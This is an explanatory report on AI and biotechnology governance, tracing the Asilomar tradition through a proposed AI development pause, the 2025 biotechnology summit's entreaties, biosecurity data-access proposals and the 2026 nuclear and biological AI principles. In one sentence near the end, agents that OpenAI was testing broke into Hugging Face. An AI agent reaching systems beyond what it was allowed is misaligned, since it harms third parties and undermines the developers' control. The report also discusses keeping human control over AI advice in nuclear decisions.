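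A vague threshold would matter if companies joined a pause. OpenAI has suggested defining thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Webtekno reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

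The number of participants explains less than it seems to, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and six company heads were enough for the White House accord in September. But the companies know less about one another's work than the biologists did. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

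Outside evaluators could reduce that ignorance. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of the promise because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Even if evaluators had complete access at one company, its rivals would learn little unless the evaluators could report what they found. Evaluators would also have to be at every important company before any company could rely on the others to slow down.

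Commentators who compared these events with the 1970s mostly focused on the incentive to break a pause. Fountain's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) presented Asilomar as the solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The 1974 moratorium is a better example than the conference, which ended the pause. Oh's *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* likewise described AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer fears that another will break the agreement and build a far more powerful model.

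Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also recalled 1975, but argued that scientific rivals may restrain themselves while commercial rivals rarely do. This is plausible, though the biologists also competed hard. Fredrickson describes how in 1971 Watson threatened to force Andrew Lewis, then a little-known NIH virologist, to hand over samples of his hybrid viruses. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazards and take precautions. Cohen and Boyer were also seeking a patent. The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the outcome was due to money.

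The effect of public funding is also uncertain. Nobody knows whether biologists complied partly because they expected NIH to act, but NIH was willing to take over the problem when they asked. AI companies that want a binding slowdown have not found the same willingness in government. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) contrasts the scientists who raised the alarm in the 1970s with the technology magnates who raise it now. In September, the two governments whose support those magnates most needed opposed a slowdown. The Trump administration argued that it would help China catch up, and Beijing denounced it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Oh.

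Some members of Congress want to go further than the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development may be more likely under the incoming Democratic majority, though Trump could veto it.

Amodei's figures give a rough idea of how much difference a law could make. Common Dreams reports that he suggested the law might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter as long. Anthropic calls its version experimental, so caution about an untested rule may explain part of the gap, but a company that waits alone also gives its rivals time to catch up.

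## The anniversary summit of February 2025

Biologists returned to Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute, a museum and library in Philadelphia, organised the meeting, called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", and about 300 people attended. Unlike the scientists at the original conference, they had no halted experiments to restart. AI was one of five themes, and the sessions on it dealt with AI as a tool for biology rather than with the AI industry in general.

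The 2025 summit led to 27 separate texts, which the organisers called "entreaties". Each needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers. The 1975 conference had ended with a single statement, and a smaller reunion in 2000 with none.

### A historian as organiser

Luis Campos, the Rice historian who led the planning, trained in both biology and the history of science. Clark describes him as the leading expert on the 1975 meeting. Campos organised the summit as that year's Gordon Cain Conference, a gathering of historians of science. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, the chosen scholar normally develops a topical theme into a public lecture, a symposium and a book. Campos planned a much larger event with Drew Endy of Stanford, a pioneer of synthetic biology, which is the design of organisms and biological parts for chosen purposes. Campos spent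 more than a year preparing, with meetings in Houston, Paris and New York and a presentation in Addis Ababa.

The organisers of 1975 were judging experiments that they or their colleagues wanted to do. Campos had no experiments of his own to protect, so he did not have that conflict of interest. But he had once been in residence at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and Endy works in the field the summit examined.

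Campos described the three conflicting memories of 1975 in his welcoming address, then proposed "a different kind of spirit of Asilomar", in which people would meet face to face. He called the gathering an effort to grapple with criticisms of the original. In this view, Asilomar is valuable as a place for argument rather than a procedure to copy, so someone could accept it without believing the standard account of far-sighted scientists. The drawback is that a meeting can satisfy this ideal without deciding anything.

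### Participants and themes

Matthew Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) is the fullest account of the summit by a participant. Cobb, a scientist who has written a history of genetic engineering, went as both contributor and observer. He met people from six continents, some of them from China and the Global South, which had sent nobody in 1975. Social scientists, policy-makers, journalists and artists attended, as did campaigners for and against genetically modified crops. Some Indigenous participants wanted to protect the biodiversity of their regions and control any use of its genetic resources.

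The organisers also recruited a group of early-career researchers, the "Next Generation Leaders". Endy told NPR that they had done so deliberately and that the group came from all over the world, in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). Clark puts the group's size at 60, while one of its members, Naomi Kosmehl of Save Our Seeds, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, gives 50 in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025). Cobb's estimate that younger researchers made up a fifth of those present fits the higher figure. In its opening statement, the group asked for as much effort to go into democratic social structures around the technology as into the technology itself.

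| Theme | Main questions in 2025 | Place in the 1975 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens research and biological weapons | How to renew the condemnation of such weapons | Left off the programme |
| AI and biotechnology | How to prevent misuse and keep the benefits | Not a subject at the time |
| Synthetic cells | Who should decide which cells to build, if any | Beyond the techniques of the time |
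| Biotechnologies beyond conventional containment | How to judge organisms meant to live outside a laboratory | Deliberate release not considered |
| Framing biotechnology's futures | Public involvement, fairness and control | Largely outside the agenda |

The Science History Institute's list omits synthetic cells and splits the last theme into "bioeconomic framing" and "flourishing". Clark and Cobb both list the five themes in the table. Participants could move between parallel working groups, and the organisers held joint sessions called "recombinations" for subjects that spanned more than one theme.

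The first theme covered biological weapons, which the 1975 conference had left out. That omission looks worse now than it did then. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Many people thought the treaty had dealt with the problem. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A session on weapons probably would not have exposed them, but it might have made the other participants less confident that the treaty had solved the problem.

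Deliberate release was the other large omission. Jonathan Silberg, a bioscientist at Rice, pointed out that farmers in the United States now use nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres. John Marken of the California Institute of Technology, who co-chaired the theme, told NPR about bacteria that might live in concrete and repair its cracks. The 1975 containment levels are no help with such organisms, because they measure how well a laboratory keeps organisms in. Participants therefore discussed "environmental safety levels" for organisms in soil, water and other open settings. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a way to measure these risks and was told that it did not.

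"Mirror life" was the danger that most resembled the one in 1974. Biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror organism would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in nature. Immune systems might fail to recognise it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who attended the summit, belonged to a group that had already called for a moratorium. As in 1974, scientists had warned about work in their own field that nobody had yet shown to be harmful. But mirror life was still theoretical when Adamala and her colleagues spoke up, while the biologists of 1974 already had the technique.

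### Twenty-seven entreaties instead of one statement

Cobb writes that the participants soon found they could not adopt even one position for each theme. They produced nearly 30 outline statements, then discussed them online for weeks after the summit. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a three-month process of drafting, revision, evaluation and endorsement. Campos announced the resulting 27 texts on 2 June 2025, and the university's library keeps them in a public archive.

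The organisers defined an entreaty as "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration". They avoided words such as "declaration" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

In 2025 a text needed only 30 names, about a tenth of the participants, to be published, even if everyone else disliked it. At the 2017 AI conference a principle needed the support of 90 per cent, so slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block it. The 2025 drafters therefore had much less reason to remove a detail because some colleagues objected to it, but they could not speak for the meeting. The rules would have allowed two groups to publish entreaties that contradicted each other.

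The rule also excluded at most a few statements, if participants drafted nearly 30 and published 27. At 30 signatures each, the 27 texts needed at least 810, or almost three for each person at the summit, so many participants must have signed several. More than 100 researchers endorsed the main entreaty on AI, but other published texts may have had only 30 signatures.

Their subjects and form vary widely. "Condemning and Making Obsolete Biological Weapons" renews the case against developing, stockpiling or using such weapons. Another, on the release of organisms into the environment, proposes a set of properties for evaluating hazards, how well they can be measured and how to reduce them. Others deal with synthetic cells and mirror life. Cobb found these entreaties on particular technologies more detailed than the rest, and thought they were implicitly meant for leading scientists, funding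 agencies and governments.

The broader texts were more aspirational. One described an economy built around community laboratories and other alternatives to conventional companies. Two dealt with genetic engineering in conservation, including attempts to bring back extinct animals, and both presented the opposing arguments without endorsing either side. The low threshold allowed people to take a firm position, but they did not always agree on one.

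Some of the 27 are not policy proposals. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) is a video from the group on Indigenous biotechnologies. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) is a personal reflection. Kong had hoped that the summit might produce a call to ban bioweapons research or an agreement to forgo mirror life. Those texts were still in progress when he wrote, and he had concluded that the field needed trust most.

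The entreaties offer nothing as usable as the containment levels of 1975, partly because the participants had no list of pending experiments to classify. The nearest equivalent is the set of properties for judging environmental release, but a regulator would still have to turn those properties into tests and limits.

### Artificial intelligence and biotechnology

The bioinformatics researcher Yana Bromberg, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Russ Altman of Stanford chaired the AI theme. The organisers had planned four working groups, but only two met, according to Kosmehl. Rice University's description also mentions two, one on governance and risk management and the other on access to data.

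Kosmehl heard a wide range of opinions about AI. Some participants considered it hype and did not want it in their laboratories. Others already used it but worried that someone might use their freely available tools to create dangerous organisms. Some saw no new kind of risk, and a small group opposed any regulation. One researcher predicted that AI would play a part in 90 per cent of biotechnology development within a decade. She expected this to widen the gap between companies and universities, which usually lack the necessary computing power and very large datasets.

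The governance group, which Vicky Yao of Rice helped to lead, agreed that one rule could not cover a whole project. Collecting data, developing an algorithm, making biological molecules and using them each carry their own risks, so the group wanted regulation that suited each stage and could change with the technology. A harmful design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, so companies that manufacture DNA to order can act as a checkpoint even if every earlier safeguard has failed.

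The data group discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on many genomes to predict and generate genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data to make the model less capable with those viruses. Within a month of its publication, a user had added such data and posted the altered model online. The safeguard resembled biological containment, but because the developers had released the model openly, they could not stop others from undoing it.

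Bromberg and other participants turned these discussions into an entreaty. Bromberg and her co-authors, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, expected AI to speed up beneficial discoveries greatly and called this one of its deepest likely contributions to society. They also warned that it could make accidents more likely and help people who wanted to cause harm, for example with biological weapons. Their proposals, which Rice University describes, would require different people to act:

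- **Developers of AI tools** would build in safeguards that make it easier to trace how someone used a tool and reduce the risk of harmful outputs.
- **Companies that make biological molecules** would adopt "AI-resilient" screening, able to recognise dangerous designs that are new as well as known ones. A check against a list of known threats could miss a design that an AI model had invented.
- **The same companies, with some form of oversight**, would use "selective revelation" to keep confidential logs of orders. The purpose is to let someone investigate a suspicious order without exposing every customer's research.
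- **Those who control access** would apply a tiered system of "data access levels" inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. Bromberg and her co-authors thought tiers would not be enough by themselves and wanted to add watermarks, encryption, checks on users' credentials and warnings about users who raise concerns.
- **Governments** would develop guidelines, regulations and incentives, and try to make them consistent between countries.

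The last proposal matters for all the others. A company that screens its orders carefully spends more and may lose customers to a competitor that screens less. If only one country requires screening, some customers can order from abroad.

It is unclear whether the tiers would apply to AI models or to data. Rice University describes them as a way to rank models by risk, but their name refers to data. The difference matters for Evo 2. Restricting access to the finished model might have stopped the user from altering it, but its developers wanted other scientists to have it. Restricting the viral data that the model lacked would have left the model open and made the data harder to get, except that much of it was already public.

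Bromberg and her co-authors admitted that nobody had yet developed or adequately evaluated many of the possible safeguards. The biologists of 1975 likewise lacked the weakened bacteria they wanted as a safeguard, and they postponed their riskier experiments until the bacteria existed. None of the proposals Rice University describes would postpone AI research in this way. The entreaty is a sensible plan for what to build, but it does not specify what researchers should do in the meantime.

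### Objections from outside and inside

On 24 February, during the summit, the campaign site GMWatch reported an open statement against it in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). By then, 49 organisations, including GMWatch, and 41 individuals had signed the statement. Most of the organisations campaign on genetic modification, farming, pesticides or ecology. The signatories said that no conclusions or policy proposals from the meeting could have democratic legitimacy, and called it "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain."

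The signatories said that some technologies, including genetic engineering and its combination with AI, threatened humanity's existence. They wanted governments to regulate biotechnology by the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. They said a regulator would need political authority, financial independence and clearly defined responsibilities. GMWatch added that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend without success. It did not say how many applicants the organisers had turned away, so it is hard to tell whether they treated critics differently. Some critics did attend. Cobb met opponents of genetic modification from Europe and the United States, and Kosmehl herself attended on a grant.

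The objection about authority is stronger. The organisers chose to issue entreaties, which are only requests, and so conceded that others would make the decisions. This partly answers the statement. But the 1975 recommendations had no legal force at first either, and NIH still based binding rules on them. People who expected the same to happen again had good reason to object before the texts existed.

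Kosmehl had come to find out how scientists would take responsibility for the risks of their work, but she found that many were more concerned about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology. Some working groups ended up discussing how to lobby ministers with success stories. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed". Participants mostly saw the danger as coming from "bad actors" elsewhere, not from their own laboratories. When somebody suggested refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, people laughed politely, and one replied that they would then have no projects left.

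She also followed the debate on environmental safety levels. On the first day, the group distinguished between farms and wild environments. By the last day, some participants wanted to drop the word "safety" from the name so that the scheme would also reflect the benefits of releasing organisms. A regulator may reasonably weigh benefits against risks, but a scale that combines the two no longer measures how dangerous an organism is, which is what made the laboratory levels useful.

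Kosmehl writes as a campaigner, and most of her quotations come from people she does not name. A few remarks cannot establish what 300 participants thought. Cobb, who is also critical of the industry, was more favourable. He reports several hours of work on measuring environmental risk and an acute awareness throughout that things could go wrong. Modesta Abugu, another participant, came away convinced of an "urgent need to center ethics, equity, and human values in biotechnology" (Abugu 2025). But Cobb confirms one of Kosmehl's main complaints, that hardly anyone directly criticised the biotechnology industry or its pursuit of profit.

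According to Clark, others were frustrated because the discussions of deliberate release produced few clear regulatory lines and they had wanted to get further. Silberg answered that he saw the summit as "the first leg of a relay race". Cobb also thought that the entreaties were beginnings, and that the organisers had accepted from the start that they would not settle everything. Clark adds that the plan left room for dissent.

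This is a fair defence of a four-day meeting with five themes. But another body has to take up the work afterwards, as NIH did in 1975, and the 2025 procedure ended in a library archive. The summit also took place as the new US administration was cutting research budgets, which NIH had relied on to enforce the original rules. Clark writes that everyone at the meeting was aware of the threat to funding, while Cobb thought most people were in denial about it.

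### What the wider invitation changed

The organisers largely answered the complaint that the 1975 agenda was too narrow by including weapons, deliberate release and the question of who benefits. But Cobb noticed that participants did not debate human genetic engineering, whose absence from the first conference had troubled Charles Weiner. They also said little about gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population such as mosquitoes, or about gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to learn how dangerous it might become.

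Cobb does not blame the organisers. They had explicitly raised gain-of-function research, and critics of gene drives attended. This suggests that participants can also narrow an agenda. When they can choose between sessions, they may prefer the subjects they work on, and by Kosmehl's account most participants at the summit worked in biotechnology.

The invitation only partly met the objection that Americans had dominated in 1975. Kosmehl writes that most participants had trained and worked in the United States, even if many were born elsewhere, and that those from the Global South had no part in organising the meeting or structuring its working groups. In an article for ISAAA AfriCenter, an advocacy body in Nairobi, a participant who supports agricultural biotechnology wrote of feeling privileged to be "among the few Africans" there. The summit did have some lasting effect on who took part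 in the debate. Two members of the younger cohort, one from India and one from Indonesia, were among the scientists who later wrote *The Spirit of Asilomar*, a paper on lessons for governing biotechnology.

Inviting a wider range of people did not give the meeting more authority. The organisers chose the guests of 2025, who answered to nobody for what they signed, whereas the Cambridge citizens' board had advised an elected council. Imperiale, one of the AI chairs, told NPR that researchers should not be the only people who help decide how science proceeds. He also doubted that a meeting like the first could happen again, because the tools had become cheap and widely available.

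The wider invitation did not settle the problem of financial interests either. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified when he learned, only weeks before the 1975 conference, of the patent application on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out at the meeting, people would have seen the attempt at self-regulation as a way to get rich. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of genetically modified organisms, points out that the private sector is far more prominent in biotechnology now. Cobb leaves it to future historians to discover whether anyone at the 2025 summit was hiding similar interests.

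Kong and many others at the summit wanted more public trust, but Kosmehl heard nobody ask why it had been lost. Less than a month earlier, Hurlbut had argued in *Science* that the habit of self-regulation was itself to blame.

### Proposals and policy since the summit

The most direct US government action on high-risk biology came in May 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH then issued guidance to carry out the restrictions, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The order cannot have been a response to the summit's entreaties, which participants were still endorsing when it was issued, and it dealt with a subject they had hardly discussed.

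By late 2026, the clearest influence of the AI entreaty was on other proposals. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, called for governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. They presented this in *Science* as an expansion of the entreaty's call for data controls, and four of the twelve authors had endorsed the entreaty. They wanted almost all other biological data to stay open and the restrictions to be regularly reassessed by governments.

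The same month, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version with five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover new data that could teach a model how a virus might become more dangerous to people. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs on a secure computer system and take away only results that someone had checked. Officials would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that doctors and scientists could share data quickly.

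This proposal is much closer to the method of 1975 than the entreaty was, because it matches precautions to levels of risk. It explicitly assumes that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire that ability. Early experiments support this assumption, since models trained without viral data did worse on tasks involving viruses. But if future models can learn the same things from ordinary biological data, the levels will need revision. Researchers are only beginning to measure what each kind of data adds to a model.

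Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues overstate the support for their idea when they write that more than 100 researchers "endorsed data controls". Those researchers endorsed an entreaty that included data controls among several proposals. The organisers had designed the format so that people could sign without accepting every part, so some signatories may well oppose the controls.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, was already pursuing a similar approach. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) recommends basing the kind of access on a tool's risk. Users could, for example, send requests to a model over the internet without receiving a copy they could alter. NTI based the framework on its own earlier work, so the summit deserves little credit for it. Jaime Yassif, who signed the AI entreaty, describes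 the framework in an article for NTI as part of a growing movement for managed access.

Yassif also answers the objection that viral data is already public. She agrees that removing it from the internet would probably fail and could harm useful research. But scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need, so controls could begin with new datasets. She considers it unresolved whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader range of data.

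None of these proposals is binding by itself. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues addressed theirs to research funders as well as governments. A funder could make data controls a condition of its grants, as NIH did with the containment rules in 1976. Such a condition would cover new data from publicly funded laboratories, but not data that companies produce with their own money.

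## Expert statements on AI in biology and nuclear security, 2024 and 2026

In 2024, researchers who use AI to design proteins published a list of promises about their own work. In June 2026, after a conference at Asilomar, a group of arms control specialists published a statement with demands for governments and AI companies.

### The protein designers' commitments

AI can propose new proteins for medicines, vaccines and materials, but the same software might help someone make a biological weapon. On 25 October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design, a University of Washington centre directed by the biochemist David Baker, held a summit on this risk in Seattle. The institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* lists computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and the White House science office among the attendees. The discussions led to ten voluntary commitments, which the signers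 released on 8 March 2024 in Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. The signers did not mention the 1975 Asilomar conference in that text, and neither did the university in its press release.

More than 90 researchers had signed by launch day, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024), and 186 had signed by April 2025. They included Baker, Harvard geneticist George Church, and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel. GeekWire noted that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, though two were on the list by 2025. As with the 2017 principles, people signed only for themselves, and their signatures did not imply endorsement by their institutions, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*.

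The most concrete promise is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry standard for screening orders for dangerous sequences. A colleague could check whether a laboratory had kept this promise by looking at its invoices. The signers suggested that such screening could become a condition of publication, which would let journals enforce the promise. Someone planning an attack would not sign, so the main benefit is to send business to careful suppliers.

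The third commitment, on suppliers, also covers only DNA that a laboratory orders from someone else, and some laboratories can make their own on a benchtop machine. Two months earlier, Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, had asked for screening and record-keeping to extend to those machines.

The other commitments leave more to each signer, who decides which risks are "meaningful" and how to carry out the commitments. Researchers promised to evaluate their software continuously and to seek to reduce all meaningful risks, for example by limiting the release of a system whose risks they could not resolve. They also promised to report concerning research practices and to review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary on the launch, described the commitments as having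 many principles and relatively few concrete actions. That is a fair description of most of the ten, but the promise about suppliers is concrete.

The same commentary suggested that the commitments might "forestall onerous regulations", much as David Baltimore had hoped in 1974. Unlike the biologists of 1975, the protein designers had not paused any of their work. They believed the benefits of their current tools far outweighed the potential for harm, and they wanted openness to be the default in decisions about releasing software.

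### The April 2026 conference

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, California, works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 8 and 9 April 2026 it brought more than 100 people to Asilomar to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological security. They came from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities. The speakers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Swiss foreign ministry, and the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

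Writing principles was a small part of the programme. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026) asked small groups to discuss possible guiding principles "if time permits", put the subject at the end of the last session, and scheduled no vote. Five days after the meeting, the Center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) announced that the conference secretariat would soon produce a statement.

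The secretariat published *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) on 18 June. Allison Berke, Stephen Herzog, Yanliang Pan, William Potter and Douglas Shaw wrote the statement. Potter directs the centre, and the other four work there or are affiliated with it. The five wrote that "We, the Secretariat" adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations among more than 100 experts".

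The figure of 100 is therefore the number of people who took part in the discussions, not the number who agreed with the result. In 1975 participants voted by show of hands, and in 2017 each principle needed the support of 90 per cent of them. If an OpenAI employee had disagreed with all seven of the 2026 principles, the published text would not show it. The principles have the considerable authority of five well-informed specialists, but readers could easily assume from the title that a conference had agreed on them.

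The procedure let the secretariat keep wording that might have failed under a 90 per cent rule, including a description of AI companies as "geopolitical actors" and a call for their legal and financial obligations to reflect "the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks". Company employees might well have objected to that.

### The seven principles

Principle 4 is the only one that clearly assigns its main duties to a particular group. The last column lists who the other principles are most likely meant for.

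| Principle | What the secretariat wants | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human survival | AI that strengthens the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons and never erodes them | Anyone deploying AI in these fields |
| 2. Human control | No AI decision to use nuclear weapons, and human power to review and override AI's advice | Nuclear-armed states |
| 3. Nonproliferation and stability | Safer research, commitments that reduce the danger of escalation, and better communication in a crisis | States and research laboratories |
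| 4. Developers' responsibility | Assessment of new capabilities before release, and support for stronger oversight as risks grow | Frontier AI companies |
| 5. Monitoring and verification | AI tools that help inspectors without weakening standards of evidence, privacy or human accountability | Inspectors and the agencies that employ them |
| 6. Global inclusion | Shared benefits, and limits on access paired with efforts to reduce the reasons for seeking weapons | States and international organisations |
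| 7. Disinformation and attacks | Safeguards against realistic falsehoods about these weapons, and protection of nuclear and biological facilities | AI companies, governments and facility operators |

The sixth principle addresses the risk that a country that cannot get a dangerous AI capability will try harder to build its own, particularly if it feels threatened. The biologists of 1975 could largely ignore this risk, but because of it the secretariat did not want to rely on restrictions alone.

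### Human control of nuclear weapons

Under principle 2, AI systems must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons." Forbidding a machine to launch a missile by itself is easier than preventing it from causing a launch indirectly. For example, an AI system could read satellite data and confidently report an incoming attack, and a president with a few minutes to decide could believe it and order a launch. The system would arguably have caused the launch even though a human gave the order.

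The secretariat anticipated something like this. It wanted leaders to be able to override AI even under severe time pressure, and it mentioned automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But the ability to override AI is of little use to a president who has no other way to check the warning.

The secretariat therefore also wanted civilian and military authorities to be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports nuclear decisions, in peacetime and in crises. With good records, an auditor could trace the president's warning back to particular satellite images. The logic is harder to audit, because researchers still cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers. On a strict reading, the principle would exclude much of modern AI from these decisions.

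New surveillance and nuclear command systems should go into service only if someone has shown that they "decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use." As written, this applies even to new systems without AI. It resembles the 1976 rule that a weakened bacterium had to pass tests before researchers could rely on it. Nobody can measure the probability of nuclear war the way biologists could count surviving bacteria, so a defence ministry would have to rely on exercises and simulations, often to judge a system it already wanted to buy.

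Herbert Lin of Stanford, who spoke at the April conference, had argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that states were unlikely to agree on limits to AI in this field, because compliance would be very hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) lists further obstacles, including the secrecy of the algorithms and command systems, mutual distrust and the fear of losing a strategic edge.

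These are strong arguments against expecting a treaty soon, but a state has good reason to follow much of principle 2 whatever its rivals do, because it gains from not starting a war by mistake. Lin himself thought that countries could reduce the risks from their own use of AI, and that AI could even strengthen human control in some settings.

Diplomats have made limited progress. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. But in 2026, negotiators reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed the language on AI from their final draft, and then failed to agree on a final document.

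### Assessing capabilities before release

Under principle 4, developers should assess what a new model can do before releasing it and recognise how it might make weapons easier to acquire or more tempting to use. Some companies already did this. The day before the conference opened, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software.

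The secretariat's more distinctive argument, made by Herzog and colleagues, was that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but specialists in weapons and conflict are needed to recognise when it creates a concrete danger. A software engineer might, for example, be alarmed by a model that can explain how a nuclear weapon works. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that a builder would still need fissile material, precision manufacturing and a means of delivery. A terrorist group without these would gain little from the explanation, while a technically advanced state might use AI to get past its remaining obstacles.

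They were more worried about biology. Designing organisms takes specialised knowledge, but AI could make it a task that software guides step by step, especially when combined with "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers. They feared that inspectors might not know where to look until work on engineering a pandemic was well under way, though they did not claim that such work would be easy.

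The principle does not specify what a company should do if the assessment reveals a serious risk. A developer could find that its model gave significant help with a pathogen, record the finding and release the model anyway. That would conflict with principle 1, but not with the duty to assess. The protein designers were clearer on this point and suggested limiting the release of systems with unresolved risks.

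An assessment before release also does not protect people from what happens during testing. A month after the secretariat published its principles, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. A company could comply fully with principle 4 and still cause such an incident.

### Why the 2026 principles are not self-regulation

The protein designers who signed the 2024 statement were regulating themselves, though with little provision for enforcement. A signatory could start keeping the promise about DNA immediately by changing supplier. The 2026 secretariat mostly made recommendations for other people. Its members cannot carry out principle 2 themselves, because none of them controls a nuclear arsenal.

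Shaw and his co-authors nevertheless wrote that their project "deliberately invokes a tradition of scientific self-governance", and cited the 1975 conference. They named a second model, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists have discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons since 1957. Pugwash is the better comparison, because those scientists were also trying to influence governments that controlled the weapons.

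Arms control specialists have no AI product to protect from strict rules, which removes one objection to the 1975 procedure, although their centre stands to gain from a permanent series of meetings that it helps to run. But they also lack the biologists' main advantage, the ability to stop the dangerous work themselves. People from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the conference, but the statement does not commit either company to anything.

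### The Asilomar Process and the response to it

The secretariat described the principles as the first statement of an "Asilomar Process", a continuing forum for AI developers, governments and weapons experts. Its purpose is "anticipatory arms control", which means agreeing on restraint before a technology enters military use or becomes hard to restrict. The organisers want shared standards and thresholds for what AI systems may do in the nuclear and biological fields. They plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN disarmament institute and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners.

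They see a gap between weapons treaties and AI summits. The nuclear treaty's review conferences move slowly because they require consensus, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective means of verification. The international AI summits held since 2023 have moved faster, but they cover so many subjects that nuclear and biological weapons can be overlooked.

Shaw and colleagues accept that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. The first meeting was a modest start by that standard. Stanford scholars covered China, Europe and Russia in the session on international perspectives, and the programme lists no speaker from an institution in China, Russia or India.

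By July 2026, "several leading AI companies" and multiple states had endorsed the need for a continuing process, according to the same source, which names none of them. Supporting further meetings is a much smaller commitment than, for example, letting auditors examine a nuclear warning system.

According to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, the AI executives Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons. They warned that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on many biotechnology questions. Semafor did not present their appeal as a response to the Asilomar principles.

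Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, is listed as a supporter of the 2024 protein-design commitments. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (October 2026), he argued that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that AI biosecurity needed clear triggers for action before a crisis. The seven principles contain no such triggers. If the Asilomar Process produced some, a company or regulator would have something definite to apply.

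### Other calls for a new Asilomar

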